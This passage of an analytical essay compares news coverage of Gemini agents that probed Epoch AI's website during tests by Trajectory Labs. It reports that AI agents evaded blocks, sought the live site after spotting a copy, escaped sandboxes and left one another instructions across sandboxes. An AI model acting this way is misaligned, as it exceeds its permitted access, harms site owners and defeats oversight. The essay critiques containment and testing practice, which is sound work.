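IT Home, Punto Informatico and DoNews leave out the caveat and treat the model's identity as settled. Tróia also names Gemini 4 Argon without qualification, though his summary is a single sentence with little room for caveats.

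The caveat is a weak reason to doubt the name. Trajectory Labs chose the model and used it through Google's API, so it should have known what it was running. Google could presumably check its own records of the company's use, and would have an obvious reason to object if the name were wrong. "Not verified" probably means only that Epoch AI could not identify a model from the traffic on its website, which almost no website owner could do.

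A careful writer could still have cited Trajectory Labs as the source for identifying the agents as Gemini. IT Home came closest by crediting the company's report for the statement that about 40 Gemini agents had probed the site. The evidence in September was better, since Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such incidents on his blog as "accidental cyberattacks", quotes the Wall Street Journal's statement that Google had confirmed Gemini's break-ins at three companies. The three November articles that treat the name as settled have headlines that are just as certain, but they report no confirmation from Google.

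### Google's response

Colantuoni writes in his first paragraph that Google knows about the tests but that it is unknown whether the company has improved its protections. He doesn't say who informed Google or when, and he doesn't quote anyone there. Google may have declined to comment, or nobody may have asked. IT Home and DoNews don't mention any contact with the company.

Google had said much more about the break-ins disclosed in September. According to Willison, it had known about them since July and decided they did not warrant public disclosure. Google said this was because the model had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real.

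The October tests may meet the first of those conditions, if Epoch AI's assurance about its data is enough to show "no harm". They fail the second, because some agents looked for the live site after recognising the copy. Google would need another defence, perhaps that the task was unusual or that it had not set up the test.

Google also had less control over the story than it had in September. Journalists then depended heavily on the description given by its security chief, Heather Adkins, who did not specify which organisations Gemini had breached, as Deccan Chronicle noted. In November the target had published its own report under its own name, so journalists could cover the incident without hearing from Google. That may be one reason the articles contain so little from the company.

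### How the articles divided the blame

IT Home is the only outlet known to have reported what Trajectory Labs admitted about its own conduct. The company said its procedure was flawed, partly because it had run the experiment without the consent of the institution the agents attacked. It also admitted that it had relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards. Both admissions appear in the fifteenth of the article's 19 paragraphs.

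The lack of consent is the most serious of these faults, because it would have been wrong even if the agents had behaved better. Nobody needs permission to send a program to read a public website, but Trajectory Labs was testing whether the model would break limits to finish a job. It therefore had reason to expect that some agents might, and it let them do so on a website whose owner did not know about the test.

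Punto Informatico presents the company much more favourably. In its account, Trajectory Labs informs Epoch AI, obtains its agreement to continue on a copy, and then responds to each new evasion with a new block. All of that fits the other accounts, but Colantuoni leaves out the admissions. By asking only whether Google has improved its protections, he implies that Google was mainly at fault.

Sulikowski mainly blames the software, writing that it "dosłownie nie przebierało w środkach", a Polish idiom for using any means available. He does not criticise Trajectory Labs in his introduction or summary, where he describes it as the company that discovered the message board and suspended the tests.

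Who was to blame for such incidents had been in question since the summer. Willison quotes Meta attributing its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the outside company that ran the test, and Anthropic describing a misunderstanding between itself and its evaluation partner. In those cases the developers had commissioned or shared in the testing, and somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. No known account of the October tests describes the agents' internet access in the first round as accidental. Tróia also calls the tests independent, which suggests that Google had no part in arranging them. If so, Google was responsible for the model and its safeguards, and Trajectory Labs for releasing the agents onto somebody else's site.

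The experts Scientific American interviewed about earlier incidents would probably have stressed different parts of this one. Mitchell thought the more immediate danger was people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm. Trajectory Labs gave its agents access but said it did not order them to hack.

Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that similar behaviour in agents from several developers may mean the problem is hard for any company to train away. He argued that the labs stand to gain billions by preventing it and still can't. On his view, an article that blames Google alone makes a general problem look like a defect in one product. His argument doesn't excuse Google, because a developer is still responsible for a fault that its competitors share.

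### Whether the protections "are not effective"

Colantuoni concludes that the test "demonstrates" (*dimostra*) that protections against misalignment do not work. This conclusion covers all models, but the test shows only that such protections don't always work. It doesn't show how often they fail, or whether they fail for models other than Gemini 4 Argon.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute show why the difference matters. In July, the institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the cases, and the other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the cases belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. A journalist who had only the total might have written that AI agents in general had misbehaved 19 times, which would have described the results poorly.

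IT Home, Punto Informatico and DoNews give no comparable breakdown for the October tests, so a few persistent agents could account for most of the attempted attacks.

### Whether only full isolation will do

Colantuoni also concludes that "the only solution" is always to use completely isolated environments, after checking that they have no exploitable weaknesses. Trajectory Labs gave similar advice, but addressed it to researchers who test for misalignment. Colantuoni omits that restriction, so his sentence can also be read as advice to anyone who uses an agent. That advice would be impractical, because many people want agents for jobs that need an internet connection, such as booking a train or comparing prices.

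It is sound as advice to testers. The offline round of the October tests even suggests that researchers need not lose much by isolating agents, since the agents still tried to get round their limits. But agents may act differently if they recognise a simulation, and some of these agents had already recognised that the Epoch AI site they saw was a copy.

Colantuoni's proviso about weaknesses deserves more than the brief clause he gives it, because several of that summer's environments were isolated only in theory. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did. OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in software that the sandbox relied on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison also quotes, wrote that agents in separate sandboxes had found a way to leave one another instructions, which changed what the recipients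 did. Cutting off internet access alone would not have prevented that, and Trajectory Labs' agents also had a shared message board.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. If they are right, risky tests need isolation, but developers would also have to make models less inclined to look for a way out. Colantuoni's article draws attention away from that second task because it treats the protections as a failure and isolation as the replacement.

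### Missing standards and promised changes

DoNews ends its brief with a different lesson, that the incident "exposes" a lack of norms for AI safety testing. The idea almost certainly came from Trajectory Labs, whose blog post, according to IT Home, said the industry had no uniform safety standards for such tests. DoNews presented this claim by an interested party as its own finding.

The company had a reason to describe the problem as an industry-wide lack of standards, since that makes one tester's mistake look less like negligence. A single incident is also weak evidence for the claim, because a company may have failed to follow a standard that exists. The series of accidents involving several testers and developers since the spring is much stronger evidence, but DoNews mentions none of them.

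Trajectory Labs could have avoided the worst mistake by following existing security practice, without new standards for AI. Security professionals have long obtained the owner's permission before testing a website's defences, whether a person or a program carries out the test. Trajectory Labs may not have thought of its experiment as a security test, which would explain the oversight without excusing it.

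DoNews also makes the company's plans sound firmer than they were. It writes that the researchers have promised to establish sandbox standards and safety guidelines for experiments, which merges two separate statements in IT Home's version. In that version, Trajectory Labs recommended sandboxes to other researchers and said it had begun to draft safety standards and recommendations for experiments of this kind. The company also hoped that publishing its mistakes would help others avoid them.

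IT Home gives no deadline for the company's draft standards and doesn't say whether anyone outside the company will check that it follows them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer described a more specific change in October, in a news report that Willison quotes. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that let staff intervene immediately and stop training if its models used the internet in ways they were not supposed to. Neither IT Home nor Punto Informatico mentions live monitoring among the lessons of the October tests, although it might have shortened the first round considerably.

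Epoch AI makes no recommendation in its summary, and IT Home, Punto Informatico and DoNews report none from it. Its advice would have been useful, because it had detected the agents without being warned and had found a way to talk to them. The articles cover what testers should do next time, but include nothing from Epoch AI about how other website owners might notice such a test or whom they should contact. Trajectory Labs' draft may also require testers to get an owner's consent in advance, but IT Home doesn't describe the draft's contents.
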